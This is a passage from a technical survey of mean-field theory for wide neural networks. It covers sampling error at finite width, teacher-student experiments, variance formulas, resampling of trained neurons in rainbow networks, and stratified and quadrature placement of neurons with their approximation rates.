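With regularization, the final network usually does not fit the data exactly. The bound still holds if μ_∞ consists of isolated points, the landscape curves upward in every direction at each of them, and the neurons approach them faster than τ^(−3/2). Suppose half of μ_∞ sits at each of two points. A fresh sample of 10,000 neurons would put 5,000 at each, give or take 50. Training can also leave unequal numbers in the two groups, but it can adjust the neurons' output weights to compensate.

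### The teacher–student test

Chen and colleagues tested the theory by training student networks to match a small teacher network. The teacher had two ReLU neurons with random directions in 16 dimensions, and the students had 128, 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 neurons. For each width, they trained 20 students from different random starting weights for 20,000 steps. They measured the average squared distance between a student's output and the mean output of the 20, and multiplied it by the width.

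In one version, the students trained on 32 fixed examples. Without regularization, both the training loss and the fluctuation on the training inputs fell below 10⁻⁸ within 1,000 steps, as the theorem predicts. With regularization, neither vanished, but the fluctuation stayed below the estimated error of fresh draws. Chen and colleagues calculated that estimate from the teacher's neurons because they did not know the final measure.

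The result without regularization is not very surprising, because networks that all pass through the same 32 points must agree there, whatever their neurons are. The theorem does not imply that they agree elsewhere, and the hinge example shows that the fluctuation can grow at other points. In the experiment, using regularization or starting all output weights at zero also lowered the fluctuation over the whole input distribution.

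A second version used the exact average loss over all inputs, which is equivalent to unlimited data. Without regularization and with random starting output weights, the squared fluctuation stayed nearly proportional to 1/N for about the first 1,000 steps. After that, it fell faster in the narrower networks. In those networks, neurons that pointed away from both teacher neurons were slowly losing output weight, which does not happen at infinite width.

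This late divergence between widths bears on a central premise of the theory, that the width goes to infinity first and the training time second. The theorems apply to a network wide enough for the training time in question, but they do not specify that width or describe the end state of a network of fixed width. Chen and colleagues leave the opposite order of limits open.

The theorems also assume that a neuron's response is a smooth function of its parameters. The ReLU students violate this assumption, so the experiment suggests that the conclusions hold beyond the cases the proofs cover. The hinge calculation avoids the problem by keeping the thresholds fixed.

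The condition on the loss is the hardest to check in advance. A loss that falls faster than τ^(−4) satisfies it, but one that falls like τ^(−2) does not. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that the loss decays exponentially when the training examples do not outnumber the input dimensions. The proof does not cover their test, which had 32 examples in 16 dimensions, though the loss still fell quickly.

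### How many neurons long training needs

Finding the width needed for a training time τ requires a bound on the gaps between neurons and their copies. The usual method assumes that a gap can grow at its maximum rate L throughout training. The bound then contains a factor e^(Lτ), so the required width is exponential in τ. This is acceptable if τ is at most of order log d, where d is the input dimension, but some targets take much longer to learn.

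Glasgow and colleagues study targets of the form σ(w*·x) with Gaussian inputs, where w* is an unknown direction and σ is an even polynomial. All neurons have output weight 1, input weights of length 1 and no bias. The difficulty of learning the target depends on the information exponent k*, the lowest degree in σ's Hermite expansion. For k* = 4 or more, a neuron receives very little signal until it points roughly towards w*.

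A simplified calculation shows why the gaps grow much less than the usual bound suggests. Let u be the overlap between a neuron's direction and w*, which typically starts near 1/√d. For k* = 4, it grows roughly like

du/dτ = u³,

with constants left out. A small gap δ between a neuron and its copy then grows like dδ/dτ = 3u²δ. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dδ/du = 3δ/u, so δ grows in proportion to u³. For d = 100, the overlap rises from 0.1 to 1 in a time of about 50, and the gap grows by a factor of 1,000. Assuming the maximum rate of 3 for the whole time would instead give a factor of more than 10⁶⁴. The gap grows quickly only when the neuron itself moves quickly, and fast movement does not last long.

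Interactions between neurons could still make errors grow exponentially. One neuron could amplify an error while turning towards w* and pass it to a second neuron, which amplifies it again as it turns, and so on. Glasgow and colleagues rule this out by showing that neurons far from w* influence one another only weakly on average, because they point in many different directions. Neurons near w* interact strongly, but the loss curves upward there, which damps the errors.

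A finite network with d^(13k*) neurons and d^(11k*) training examples is provably large enough to follow the mean-field limit until it learns the target to a fixed accuracy, which takes time of order d^((k*−2)/2) or less. Both numbers are polynomial in d, so long training does not inherently require exponential width. But they are far too large to guide practice. For k* = 4 and d = 10, the theorem's width is 10⁵² neurons.

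The general version of the theorem covers targets made of finitely many teacher neurons in a symmetric arrangement. It also requires further stability conditions, though Glasgow and colleagues doubt that all of them are necessary. The theorem bounds the distance from the mean-field limit but does not show that trained neurons do better than fresh draws. Because the output weights are fixed, it also leaves out the dependence between a and (w, b) that training normally creates.

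### An explicit formula for the variance

The central limit theorem for stochastic gradient descent describes the fluctuation with an equation that has random terms, and this equation does not directly give the fluctuation's size. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Descours, Guillin and colleagues, 2026) solves the equation and obtains an explicit covariance. It also fills a gap in the 2022 proof by showing that, in the limit, the noise from the examples is independent of the initial fluctuation.

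For the output at an input x after training time τ, with learning rate α and batches of B examples, the variance of the fluctuation is

Var[h_0(θ)] + (α²/B) ∫₀^τ Var[Q_s] ds.

The function h_s(θ) measures how much a neuron at θ at time s influences the final output at x, both directly and through its effect on other neurons. At the end of training, it is the neuron's contribution φ_θ(x). Solving a transport equation backward in time along the mean-field path gives h_s at earlier times. The first term of the formula is the variance of h_0 for a randomly drawn starting neuron. In the second term, αQ_s is N times the effect that one training example at time s has on the final output.

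For the hinges, suppose every example gives the value at x = 1 as 1/2 plus independent noise of variance v. The influence of a neuron with output weight a and threshold t is then h_s = a(1 − t) exp(−α(τ − s)/3), and the variance at x = 1 is

(1/12) exp(−2ατ/3) + (αv/6B)(1 − exp(−2ατ/3)).

The error from the initial draw decays as before, but noise in the examples keeps adding new fluctuations. With α = 1, v = 1/4 and one example per step, the variance falls from 0.083 to 0.042 and stays there. With batches of 20, it falls to 0.002. Chen and colleagues' result that fluctuations vanish therefore does not extend to noisy examples with a constant learning rate.

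Descours and colleagues tested the formula on a target with one input, x³ plus a little noise, using tanh neurons without output weights. For reference, they trained 20,000 networks of 2,000 neurons each, for 20,000 steps in batches of 20, which gave the variance at each input with a relative error below 1%. To evaluate the formula, they used a single network of 10,000 neurons as a stand-in for the mean-field limit and solved the backward equation on a grid. They repeated this with 16 such networks. The results agreed well with the reference, and they attribute the remaining differences mainly to the randomness of the stand-in.

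They suggest that the formula could replace deep ensembles, a common way to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. An ensemble is several networks trained from different starting weights, and the spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty. The formula would give this spread without training many networks.

At present this would rarely save computation. By a rough count from the costs that Descours and colleagues state, five networks like those in the test take about 4 billion elementary operations. Solving the backward equation with their step sizes takes well over a trillion for each input x, even if the grid covers only a square of side 2 in the two parameters. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of parameters per neuron, so this method is infeasible for images.

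The variance of the output is the formula's result divided by N, so it goes to zero as networks get wider, even at inputs far from any training data. This variance measures how much the prediction depends on the starting weights and the order of the examples, so a very wide network could have almost none and still be wrong.

### Depth and the size of the sample

In some deep networks, neurons in different layers also act as one large sample. A residual network passes a vector of D numbers through L blocks, each of which adds a small correction to it. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, study blocks with one hidden layer of M units, in which each correction is 1/L times an average over M neurons. They prove that after a fixed number of training steps, the typical error per entry of the vector, compared with an infinitely large network, is at most of order

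1/L + √(D/(LM)) + 1/√D.

The middle term is a Monte Carlo error with sample size LM, the total number of hidden units in the network. Each block has a sampling error of order √(D/M), which is divided by L when the block's output is added to the vector. The errors of different blocks are nearly independent, so their sum is only about √L times as large as one of them, which gives a total of order √(D/(LM)). Doubling the depth therefore reduces this term as much as doubling the hidden width. The factor D appears because the initial weights grow with √D in this scaling. The other two terms come from replacing a continuous depth with L separate blocks and from the finite length of the vector.

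In experiments with 50 blocks, tanh units and 15 training steps, the error in the vector depended on M and D as predicted. The error in the network's output was smaller, and Chaintron and colleagues conjecture that its middle term is D/(LM), without the square root. The output averages over the D entries of the vector, which cancels most of the independent errors and leaves mainly the effect of their interactions.

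The theorem requires a smooth activation function and a hidden width M at least proportional to D. Its constants grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and examples, so it does not cover long training. Even with the best choice of L, M and D, the bound falls only as P^(−1/6) for a network with P parameters, so halving it takes 64 times as many parameters. Under the conjecture, halving the error of the output would take 32 times as many.

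## Resampling the neurons of trained networks

Training coordinates a network's neurons, though often too weakly to see in any few of them. Resampling removes this coordination. We replace the trained neurons with independent draws from a distribution that resembles them and measure how much of the network's performance returns. There are three versions of the test:

| Procedure | What it keeps | What it removes |
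|---|---|---|
| Draw whole neurons, with replacement, from the network itself | The distribution of neurons, including the link between a and (w, b) | Coordination between neurons |
| Draw new hidden parameters and refit the output weights | The distribution of the hidden parameters | The original output weights (the refit coordinates the new neurons) |
| Fit a joint distribution to whole neurons and draw from it | Whatever the fitted distribution captures | Coordination, and everything the fit misses |

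A successful test shows that the distribution of a trained network's neurons is enough to reproduce the network, at least to the accuracy measured. It cannot show that the trained neurons were independent, because coordinated and independent neurons can have the same distribution.

### Redrawing from the network itself

Suppose a trained network f_N has neurons with contributions φ_1, …, φ_N, and we draw M of them with replacement to form a new network f*. The variance identity for independent neurons applies, with the empirical measure as the population:

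E‖f* − f_N‖² = (1/M)(average of ‖φ_j‖² − ‖f_N‖²).

With M large enough, f* always reproduces the network, even if someone set its neurons by hand. Reproducing the network at M = N is more informative, because it rules out dependence on a few dominant neurons. A redraw of N neurons misses any given neuron with probability about 37%. In the three-class ReLU network of van Meegen and Sompolinsky, where three outlier neurons produced almost all of the output, a redraw would include all three only about a quarter of the time.

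Comparing the error before and after redrawing the neurons can also reveal whether they were coordinated. At any input, the redraw adds the variance of a fresh sample to the variance already present. If the neurons were independent, these two variances are nearly equal, so the squared error nearly doubles. The increase can be much larger if they were coordinated. The table shows this for wide networks of hinges with uniform thresholds. The trained networks are those from the previous section, whose output weights were fitted to the single value 1/2 at x = 1. All entries are standard deviations of the fluctuation.

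| x | Untrained | Untrained, redrawn | Trained | Trained, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.051 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 | 0.161 | 0.228 | 0.090 | 0.185 |
| 0.75 | 0.248 | 0.351 | 0.077 | 0.260 |
| 1.00 | 0.289 | 0.408 | 0 | 0.289 |

At x = 0.75, redrawing multiplies the squared error of the trained network by 11. At x = 1, it restores all the sampling error that training had removed. But with 10,000 neurons this error is only about 0.003, compared with a target of 0.5, so the redrawn network would pass a test that measured only rough performance, even though redrawing removes all the coordination between the neurons.

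*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) uses this kind of redraw to simulate larger networks without having to train them. The study began with 50 recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back as input. Each had 100 neurons and had learned to keep three bits in memory. The study created additional neurons by resampling the existing ones, and multiplied one set of weights by 100 divided by the new number of neurons. Nine numbers describe each neuron, and the redraw keeps them together.

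The paper states that this exactly preserves the equations for the network's three latent variables, the quantities that summarize its activity. That is true if every neuron is copied equally often, but random draws preserve the equations only on average, with an error of order 1/√N for N neurons.

### Refitting the output weights

Drawing new hidden parameters and then refitting the output weights is an easier test to pass, because the refit can correct most of the sampling error. Take N hinges with uniform random thresholds and add one hinge fixed at 0. With suitable output weights, this network can pass through the parabola x²/2 at 0, at every threshold and at 1. Between two neighbouring thresholds a distance h apart, the integral of the squared error is h⁵/120. Averaging over random thresholds gives an expected squared error of

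1/((N + 2)(N + 3)(N + 4)(N + 5)).

For 100 hinges this is 8.7 × 10⁻⁹, about 38,000 times smaller than the 1/(30N) for hinges with output weight 1. A least-squares refit does at least as well.

Refitting can also hide a poor choice of distribution. Thresholds with density 2t gave an infinite variance when importance sampling fixed the output weights, but with refitted weights the expected squared error falls at least as fast as N^(−5/2). Refitting still fails only when the distribution leaves out necessary neurons, as when thresholds are confined to [0, 1/2]. It therefore tests whether the hidden parameters cover the right region, but gives little information about how the original output weights depended on them.

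Fang, Dong and Zhang (2019) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Over Parameterized Two-level Neural Networks Can Learn Near Optimal Feature Representations*. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 tanh units on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model, to turn random starting weights plus noise into weights that resemble trained ones. They used this model to generate the hidden parameters of a new network with ten units, kept those parameters fixed and trained the output weights. They called the procedure feature repopulation.

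On both datasets, the ten generated units reached lower training loss and test error than ten units with random Gaussian weights, so the trained distribution is clearly better than the initial one. This is a low standard, however, because Fang and colleagues chose to use ten units because random ones would be almost useless at that number. The comparison does not measure how much of the original network's accuracy the distribution preserves.

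Pictures of the trained and generated MNIST weights both showed edges and other patterns in the centre of the image. The generated patterns were blurrier, which Fang and colleagues attribute to their generative model. The weights for the corners still looked random, which is expected because the corners of MNIST images are almost always blank and blank pixels produce no gradient.

Fang and colleagues also argue that training finds a nearly optimal population of neurons. They judge a population by the mean square of its output weights, which bounds the sampling error when the hidden responses are bounded. If a target needs hidden parameters only in two narrow windows, each of width 2a, the best Gaussian population requires about 1/a times as many neurons by this measure as a population confined to the windows. For a given signed measure, the output weights of the best population all have the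 same absolute value. According to their theorem, noisy gradient descent approaches this population when it penalizes the output weights much more strongly than the hidden parameters.

Their formula for the final distribution supports this only if the noise is also weak. In the formula, a neuron's mean output weight is proportional to the correlation between its response and the gradient of the loss. Reversing the sign of a tanh unit's hidden parameters reverses the sign of this correlation, so the correlation must pass through zero somewhere in between and its absolute value cannot be constant. When the noise is weak, hardly any neurons remain where the correlation is small, so the claim is approximately true.

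### Deriving the distribution from the target

One can also derive a distribution from the target function and compare it with the trained neurons. This is a stricter comparison than fitting a distribution to the neurons, because the derived distribution does not depend on them. The two may differ even if the network fits the target perfectly, since many distributions represent the same function.

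*Ridge Regression with Over-Parametrized Two-Layer Networks Converge to Ridgelet Spectrum* compares learned parameters with the form of the ridgelet transform that a quadratic penalty selects. Scatter plots of the parameters closely resembled this spectrum. The convergence theorem concerns an idealized form of training, so the agreement suggests that the theorem's conclusion holds more widely. The paper conjectures that the layers of a deep network also converge to ridgelet spectra.

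Comparing scatter plots shows which regions contain neurons, but it is a weak test of the function they compute. The positive and negative parts of a ridgelet spectrum can largely cancel, so an error that is small relative to either part can be large relative to the target, as with the backward hinges and the line earlier.

Lee made similar comparisons in 2026 with explicit ReLU representations of polynomials, in which the hinges never have a positive bias. Lee trained networks on the squared distance from a point c, with Gaussian inputs centred at c. With c at the origin, the biases were mostly negative, as predicted. With c moved away from the origin, both positive and negative biases occurred. Lee's construction also predicts this if the network in effect uses coordinates centred at c, because shifting the coordinates changes the biases. In both cases the distribution of the input weights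 stayed very close to the initial one, which Lee did not find surprising because the target depends only on the distance from c.

Another target had three inputs with different roles:

x_1² + x_2² + x_3² + x_1x_2x_3 + 10x_1⁴ + 10x_2⁴.

After training, the covariance matrix of the input weights was close to diagonal, with about equal variances for x_1 and x_2 and a much smaller variance for x_3. This is consistent with a representation that first rescales the inputs to reduce the Fischer norm of the fourth-degree terms, which appears in Lee's error bounds. But gradient descent could produce the same pattern without optimizing that norm, simply because the target varies most along x_1 and x_2.

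Lee names two obstacles to a conclusive test. The change of coordinates that a trained network corresponds to is unknown, and the optimal sampling density is hard to calculate, so the exact distribution that the trained neurons should match is unclear.

### Rainbow networks

Resampling one layer of a deep network replaces its units with new ones that have no counterparts in the old layer, so the next layer's weights no longer match their inputs. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) solve this problem in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* by rotating the next layer's weights.

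Let h(x) be the vector of a layer's d outputs, divided by √d. The dot product of h(x) and h(x′) is then an average over units:

h(x)·h(x′) = (1/d) Σ σ(w_i·x) σ(w_i·x′).

If the units are independent draws from one distribution, the law of large numbers makes this average nearly the same for every wide sample. Two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ only by a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. A resampled layer therefore contains almost the same information as the old one, but in rotated coordinates. Applying the same rotation to the next layer's weights makes them match the new coordinates.

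Guth and colleagues call a network built in this way a rainbow network. In the Gaussian version, each layer's weights have mean zero and a covariance matrix estimated from a trained network. Sampling proceeds from the input upwards:

1. Draw the weights of the first layer from a Gaussian with the estimated covariance.
2. Pass the training images through the new layer and find the rotation that brings its outputs closest to those of the trained network.
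3. Apply this rotation to the covariance of the next layer, draw that layer's weights, and repeat.
4. Rotate the trained classifier, the final layer, to match the last hidden layer.

This procedure redraws each unit's incoming weights. A unit's outgoing weights belong to the units of the next layer, so the rotation does what the link between a and (w, b) does in a network with one hidden layer.

The main test used a scattering network with seven hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10. A scattering network is a convolutional network whose spatial filters are fixed wavelets, small wave patterns of different orientations. Each channel passes through five of these filters, and training only determines how to combine the results. At the largest width tested, the accuracies on test images were as follows:

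| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained | 92% |
| Gaussian resample | 85% |
| Gaussian resample with retrained classifier | 89% |

Resampling preserves most of the accuracy, since random guessing would score 10%. But the error rate rises from 8% to 15%, or to 11% with a retrained classifier. Most classifiers that use similar kernels without learned features score below 83%, which suggests that the learned covariances matter. However, Guth and colleagues also cite an untrained kernel for an infinitely wide convolutional network that reached 90%, so the comparison is not decisive.

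The drop of seven points reflects the loss of coordination, the loss of any non-Gaussian structure in the weights, and estimation errors in the covariances and rotations. Retraining the classifier recovers four of the seven points, but it also coordinates the output weights with the new sample. Each rotation also fits the new layer to the trained network's outputs. A rotation in 512 dimensions has about 131,000 free parameters, so the resample uses more information from the trained network than the covariances alone. Guth and colleagues computed the rotations on training images and measured accuracy on test images, so simple overfitting cannot explain the resample's accuracy.

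### The effect of width

The resample came closer to the trained network as the width increased. The law of large numbers explains part of this, since the dot products of a wider layer vary less from one sample to another. Guth and colleagues prove that their mean squared error falls at least like 1/d. The error after rotation has a slower bound, d^(−η), with

η = (α − 1)/(4α − 2),

where the variances of the layer's principal components fall like m^(−α) with their rank m. The exponent η lies between 0 and 1/4 and does not depend on the number of inputs. In the trained networks α was close to 1, where the bound guarantees almost no improvement, yet the measured error still fell with width. The bound may therefore be pessimistic.

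Another problem is that the trained weights of narrow networks seem to become less Gaussian. In a wide network, many units can together represent one direction, while in a narrow one a single unit may have to specialize. Harder tasks probably require more width for the same reason. When Guth and colleagues repeated the analysis on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the Gaussian approximation was inadequate at the widths used in practice.

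The idea of rotation holds more widely than the Gaussian model. Guth and colleagues compared networks trained from different starting weights after rotating their layers to match. The remaining differences shrank as width increased in every layer of the scattering networks. In ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, they shrank in most layers, but in the last few the error was still as large as the signal.

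### When a Gaussian is enough

A Gaussian fit keeps only the mean and covariance of the weights. Two hinge networks show when this is enough. Both have thresholds t uniform on [0,1] and output weights a of +1 or −1. In the first, which is the earlier network with linked signs, a changes from +1 to −1 at t = 1/2. In the second, a is +1 in the outer quarters of the interval and −1 in the middle half.

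If we fit a joint Gaussian to a and t, the new neurons average to

E[a max(0, x − t)] = −Cov(a, t) · P(t < x),

because a has mean zero in both networks. With the sign change at 1/2, the covariance is −1/4. With outer and middle signs, it is exactly zero by symmetry.

| x | Sign change at 1/2 | Its Gaussian resample | Outer and middle signs | Its Gaussian resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.031 | 0 |
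| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |

The Gaussian resample roughly reproduces the function when the sign changes once, but does not reproduce it at all when the sign changes twice. Both original networks are samples from valid parameter measures, so a failed Gaussian resample does not refute the sampled-neuron view.

Standard convolutional networks fail the Gaussian test for a similar reason. Their learned spatial filters often respond to one orientation and one frequency, such as a vertical edge. Filters sampled from a Gaussian with the same covariance are random blends of all the learned ones, and few have a clear orientation. A scattering network avoids this because its oriented filters are fixed and never resampled. For other networks, Guth and colleagues suggest mixtures of Gaussians, in which each component could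 represent a different type of unit.

Even in the scattering network, the weights were only approximately Gaussian. Guth and colleagues removed the estimated covariance from the trained weights and compared the eigenvalues of what remained with those of a random Gaussian matrix. The share of eigenvalues outside the expected range was 2% in layer 2, 4% in layer 4 and 8% in layer 6. In layer 6, it had been over 25% before they removed the covariance. The covariance therefore accounts for most of the structure visible in the eigenvalues, but many non-Gaussian matrices would pass the same test.

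Much of the covariance is unnecessary. In a smaller scattering network with three hidden layers, projecting a layer's weights from 128 dimensions onto about 30 did not reduce accuracy. Training had increased the variance along those 30 or so directions and left the rest close to its random initialization.

### From starting weights to trained weights

The way the weights changed during training helps to explain why the Gaussian resample worked. Guth and colleagues followed a layer of 512 units and found that training mainly stretched the cloud of weight vectors along a few directions. The units kept nearly the same positions relative to one another. In matrix form,

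W_trained ≈ W_start C^(1/2),

where C is the learned covariance. Undoing the stretch approximately recovers the starting weights. Since these were independent Gaussians, and all units undergo the same stretch, the trained units should look like independent draws from a Gaussian with covariance C.

This is indirect evidence that the neurons are approximately independent, and it fits the theory of propagation of chaos. It does not rule out small coordinated shifts like those that removed the hinge network's sampling error at x = 1.

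Guth and colleagues do not claim to have verified that units within a layer are independent beyond the Gaussian case. They also point out that their convergence theorem extends to dependent units, provided the distribution of the units converges to the right limit. So two wide networks can have matching layers after rotation even if the units within each network are dependent.

In *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features*, Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) calculate the test error of a Gaussian rainbow network whose output weights are refitted by ridge regression, as the numbers of units and training examples grow in proportion. They prove that this error depends on the hidden layers only through the covariance of the last layer's outputs and its covariance with the features that generate the labels. Two networks that agree in these covariances have nearly the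 same test error, whatever their individual weights. This explains how a network can still perform well after every unit is resampled and the output weights are refitted.

The theorem assumes that the last layer's outputs have mean zero and that the inputs are Gaussian or similarly well behaved. Schröder and colleagues found that the formula also described the learning curves of some networks trained by gradient descent in the lazy regime, where the weights hardly move. It is therefore less informative about networks that learn very different features.

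### Training neurons one at a time

In *Mean field sequence*, a 2026 post from the research group Principles of Intelligence, Dmitry and Lauren created independent neurons without fitting any distribution. They first trained a wide network with two inputs, one hidden layer and a bounded activation function on unlimited data. When plotted, the input weights of its neurons formed a cloverleaf shape. They then trained 2,048 neurons separately, each from its own random start, on the difference between the target and the trained network's output, and combined these neurons into a new network.

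The new neurons formed the same cloverleaf, and the combined network had a very similar loss. As a control, Dmitry and Lauren repeated the procedure with a background network that behaved more like a Gaussian process, and the new neurons did not match it. Separately trained neurons therefore do not always form a cloverleaf.

It may seem odd that neurons trained on the remaining error reproduce the whole function. The hinge network shows how this can happen. Fix uniform thresholds, train the output weights on the value 1/2 at x = 1, and add a penalty of λ/2 times the average squared output weight. If F is the output of a very wide network at x = 1, training stops when

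a(t) = (1/2 − F)(1 − t)/λ.

The average of a(t)(1 − t) must equal F, which gives F = (1/2)/(1 + 3λ). With λ = 0.01, the output is 0.485 and the remaining error is 0.015. A new neuron trained on this error with the same weak penalty ends with the same output weight as an existing neuron with the same threshold. The outputs of many new neurons therefore average 0.485, not 0.015.

If the background output were 0.4 instead, the remaining error would be 0.1 and the new neurons would average 3.3. The average of the new neurons matches the background output only at the right value of F. Physicists call this condition self-consistency, and it is the basis of mean-field theory.

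The experiment supports the sampled-neuron view more directly than a Gaussian fit does, because the new neurons keep the full shape of the distribution and are independent given the background. At the accuracy of the comparison, the network did not need coordination between its neurons to reach a similar loss, but the original neurons may still have been coordinated. In the hinge example with 2,048 neurons, the sampling error at x = 1 is about 0.0096 when the neurons are trained separately and about 0.0003 when they are trained jointly. Joint training makes this error 34 times smaller because the neurons respond to the error that their particular thresholds cause, whereas separately trained neurons respond only to the error of the background.

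## Placing neurons better than at random

Joint training reduces the hinge network's sampling error by fitting the output weights to randomly drawn thresholds. Quadrature also selects the thresholds deliberately, approximating the integral by a weighted sum at those points. The gain is very large when each neuron has one free parameter, but it shrinks to almost nothing when there are hundreds.

### Four ways to place 100 hinges

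With output weight 1 and N = 100 independent uniform thresholds, the error of the hinge network at x = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.029. Now divide [0,1] into 100 equal cells and draw one threshold at random in each. The number of thresholds below any point then differs from its expected value by less than one, so the slope of the network is off by less than 1/N everywhere. The error at x = 1 is the average of 100 independent deviations, each with standard deviation 1/(N√12), which gives

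1/√(12N³) ≈ 0.00029.

Putting every threshold at the midpoint of its cell removes the remaining randomness. Each straight piece of the network is then tangent to the parabola at a cell boundary. The gap between the two curves is largest at the thresholds, where it equals 1/(8N²) = 0.0000125.

| Thresholds of the 100 hinges | Typical error at x = 1 | Root-mean-square error on [0,1] |
|---|---|---|
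| Independent and uniform | 0.029 | 0.018 |
| One random threshold per cell | 0.00029 | 0.00020 |
| Midpoints | 0 | 0.0000056 |
| Midpoints, redrawn with replacement | 0.029 | 0.018 |

No other arrangement does much better than the midpoints. A network with 100 thresholds has at most 101 straight pieces on [0,1], so at least one piece covers an interval of length 1/101 or more. The best straight line on an interval of length h differs from x²/2 by h²/16 somewhere. For any choice of thresholds and output weights, the largest error is therefore at least 0.0000061, about half the largest error with the midpoints.

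Redrawing the midpoint network's neurons brings the error at x = 1 back to 0.029 (last row of the table). As with the balanced signs, the coordination is hard to detect from pairs of neurons. If we list the thresholds in random order, any two have a correlation of about −0.01, both for the midpoints and for one random threshold per cell.

### How stratified sampling works

Drawing one threshold per cell is a case of stratified sampling, a standard way to reduce variance in surveys. Xu (2020), in *The Finite Neuron Method and Convergence Analysis*, derives its error for neural networks, with the aim of using them to solve differential equations. The general procedure has three steps:

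1. Divide the set of possible neurons into cells, and let p_i be the probability of cell i under the parameter measure.
2. Draw about p_i N neurons independently from the parameter measure restricted to cell i.
3. Average the contributions within each cell, and add up these averages with weights p_i.

Suppose every p_i N is a whole number. At a given input, let m_i and v_i be the mean and variance of a neuron's contribution within cell i, and let f be the overall mean. The expected squared errors are then

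independent draws: (1/N) [Σ p_i v_i + Σ p_i (m_i − f)²]

stratified draws: (1/N) Σ p_i v_i.

Under stratification every cell contributes its correct share, so differences between cells no longer add to the variance, and only the variation inside cells remains. With N equal cells for the hinges, the variance v_i within each cell at x = 1 is 1/(12N²), compared with 1/12 for the whole interval.

The gain depends on the width of the cells, which shrinks more slowly with N the more free hidden parameters, D, a neuron has. Each of N cells spans about N^(−1/D) of each parameter's range. With a million cells, that is a millionth of the range for D = 1, but 25% for D = 10, 87% for D = 100 and 98% for D = 784. A ReLU neuron's response changes at most in proportion to the change in its hidden parameters, so the error falls like N^(−1/2 − 1/D). This is the N^(−3/2) rate of the hinges for D = 1 and practically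 the Monte Carlo rate for D = 784.

Usually p_i N is not a whole number, so the number of neurons in each cell has to be rounded. Klusowski and Barron (2016), in *Approximation by Combinations of ReLU and Squared ReLU Ridge Functions*, show that the effect on the exponent depends on whether the output weights may vary in size. A ReLU neuron with d inputs has d free hidden parameters once its input weights are normalized. If the output weights may vary in size, they can compensate for the rounding, and the exponent is 1/2 + 1/d. If they must all have the same absolute value, they cannot, so rounding 3.4 neurons to 3 or 4 leaves an error. Over M cells these errors add up to order √M/N, so the construction has to use fewer and larger cells. With the best choice of cell size, the exponent is 1/2 + 1/(d + 2).

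### Sharper rates and their limits

For ReLU, there are better methods than stratified sampling, just as midpoints are better than random thresholds in cells. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, trace the improvements in the L² error for functions with variation norm at most 1. Makovoz first beat the Monte Carlo rate, with exponent 1/2 + 1/(2d) for certain sigmoidal neurons. Klusowski and Barron obtained 1/2 + 1/d, and the highest of these exponents for ReLU is 1/2 + 3/(2d), which Siegel and Xu credit to Bach. Bach obtained it from the geometric problem of approximating zonoids, which are certain convex bodies, by sums of finitely many line segments.

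Siegel and Xu reach the same exponent by a different method and extend it to powers of ReLU. For the activation function max(0, z)^k, their exponent is 1/2 + (2k + 1)/(2d). A neuron's response varies smoothly with its hidden parameters, so within each cell they approximate the response by a polynomial in these parameters, fitted to neurons at a few fixed points. These fixed neurons represent most of the function, and only the small remainder needs random sampling.

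At a fixed input x, a hinge's response max(0, x − t) is linear in the threshold t except for a kink at t = x. Linear interpolation between the ends of a cell is therefore exact in every cell except the one containing x. That cell has weight 1/N and the remainder there is of order 1/N, so the error is of order 1/N². The general formula gives the same exponent for d = 1 and k = 1.

This table compares the exponents for ReLU. An exponent of 0.6 means that the error falls like N^(−0.6).

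| Hidden parameters | Exponent | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws suited to the target | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stratified draws suited to the target | 1/2 + 1/d | 1 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Best choice for the target | 1/2 + 3/(2d) | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.515 |
| Best choice made before seeing the target | 3/(2d) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

For d = 100, sampling from a suitable distribution thus gives nearly the best achievable exponent. The largest loss comes from fixing the hidden parameters in advance. The rates leave out constants, which Siegel and Xu warn may be quite large.

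Lower bounds show that the rate in the third row is optimal. Klusowski and Barron proved a weaker lower bound by counting functions. The R^d waves sin(πθ·x), where each entry of θ is a whole number from 1 to R, are mutually orthogonal on the cube, and they all belong to the class after division by a constant times R². Averaging different subsets of these scaled waves gives a collection of functions whose size is exponential in R^d and whose pairwise distances are of order R^(−2−d/2). The number of distinguishable networks with N neurons is only exponential in about N log N. To approximate all the functions closely enough to tell them apart, N must therefore be nearly as large as R^d, so the error for some of them is at least about N^(−1/2 − 2/d). This leaves the best exponent between 1/2 + 3/(2d) and 1/2 + 2/d. Siegel and Xu used a better collection of nearly orthogonal functions to show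 that it is 1/2 + 3/(2d) for networks with bounded output weights.

These bounds concern the hardest function in a class. The target x_1²/2 on a 100-dimensional cube is much easier, because hinges along the first axis with evenly spaced thresholds approximate it with an error of order 1/N². According to *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (2021), most of the corresponding questions are open when error is measured in L^p norms with p ≠ 2, and so is the analogous theory for deeper networks.

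### Random positions with corrected weights

Output weights can supply much of the benefit of good placement even if the hidden parameters are independent draws. Ballarin, Gonon and Grigoryeva (2026), in *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves*, prove this with a weighting rule from numerical integration. The rule replaces the factor 1/N of neuron j by

(1 + N V_j − D_j)/N.

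Here V_j is the probability that a fresh draw would land closer to neuron j than to any other neuron, and D_j is the number of neurons whose nearest neighbour is neuron j. Isolated neurons get more weight than crowded ones because they represent a larger region.

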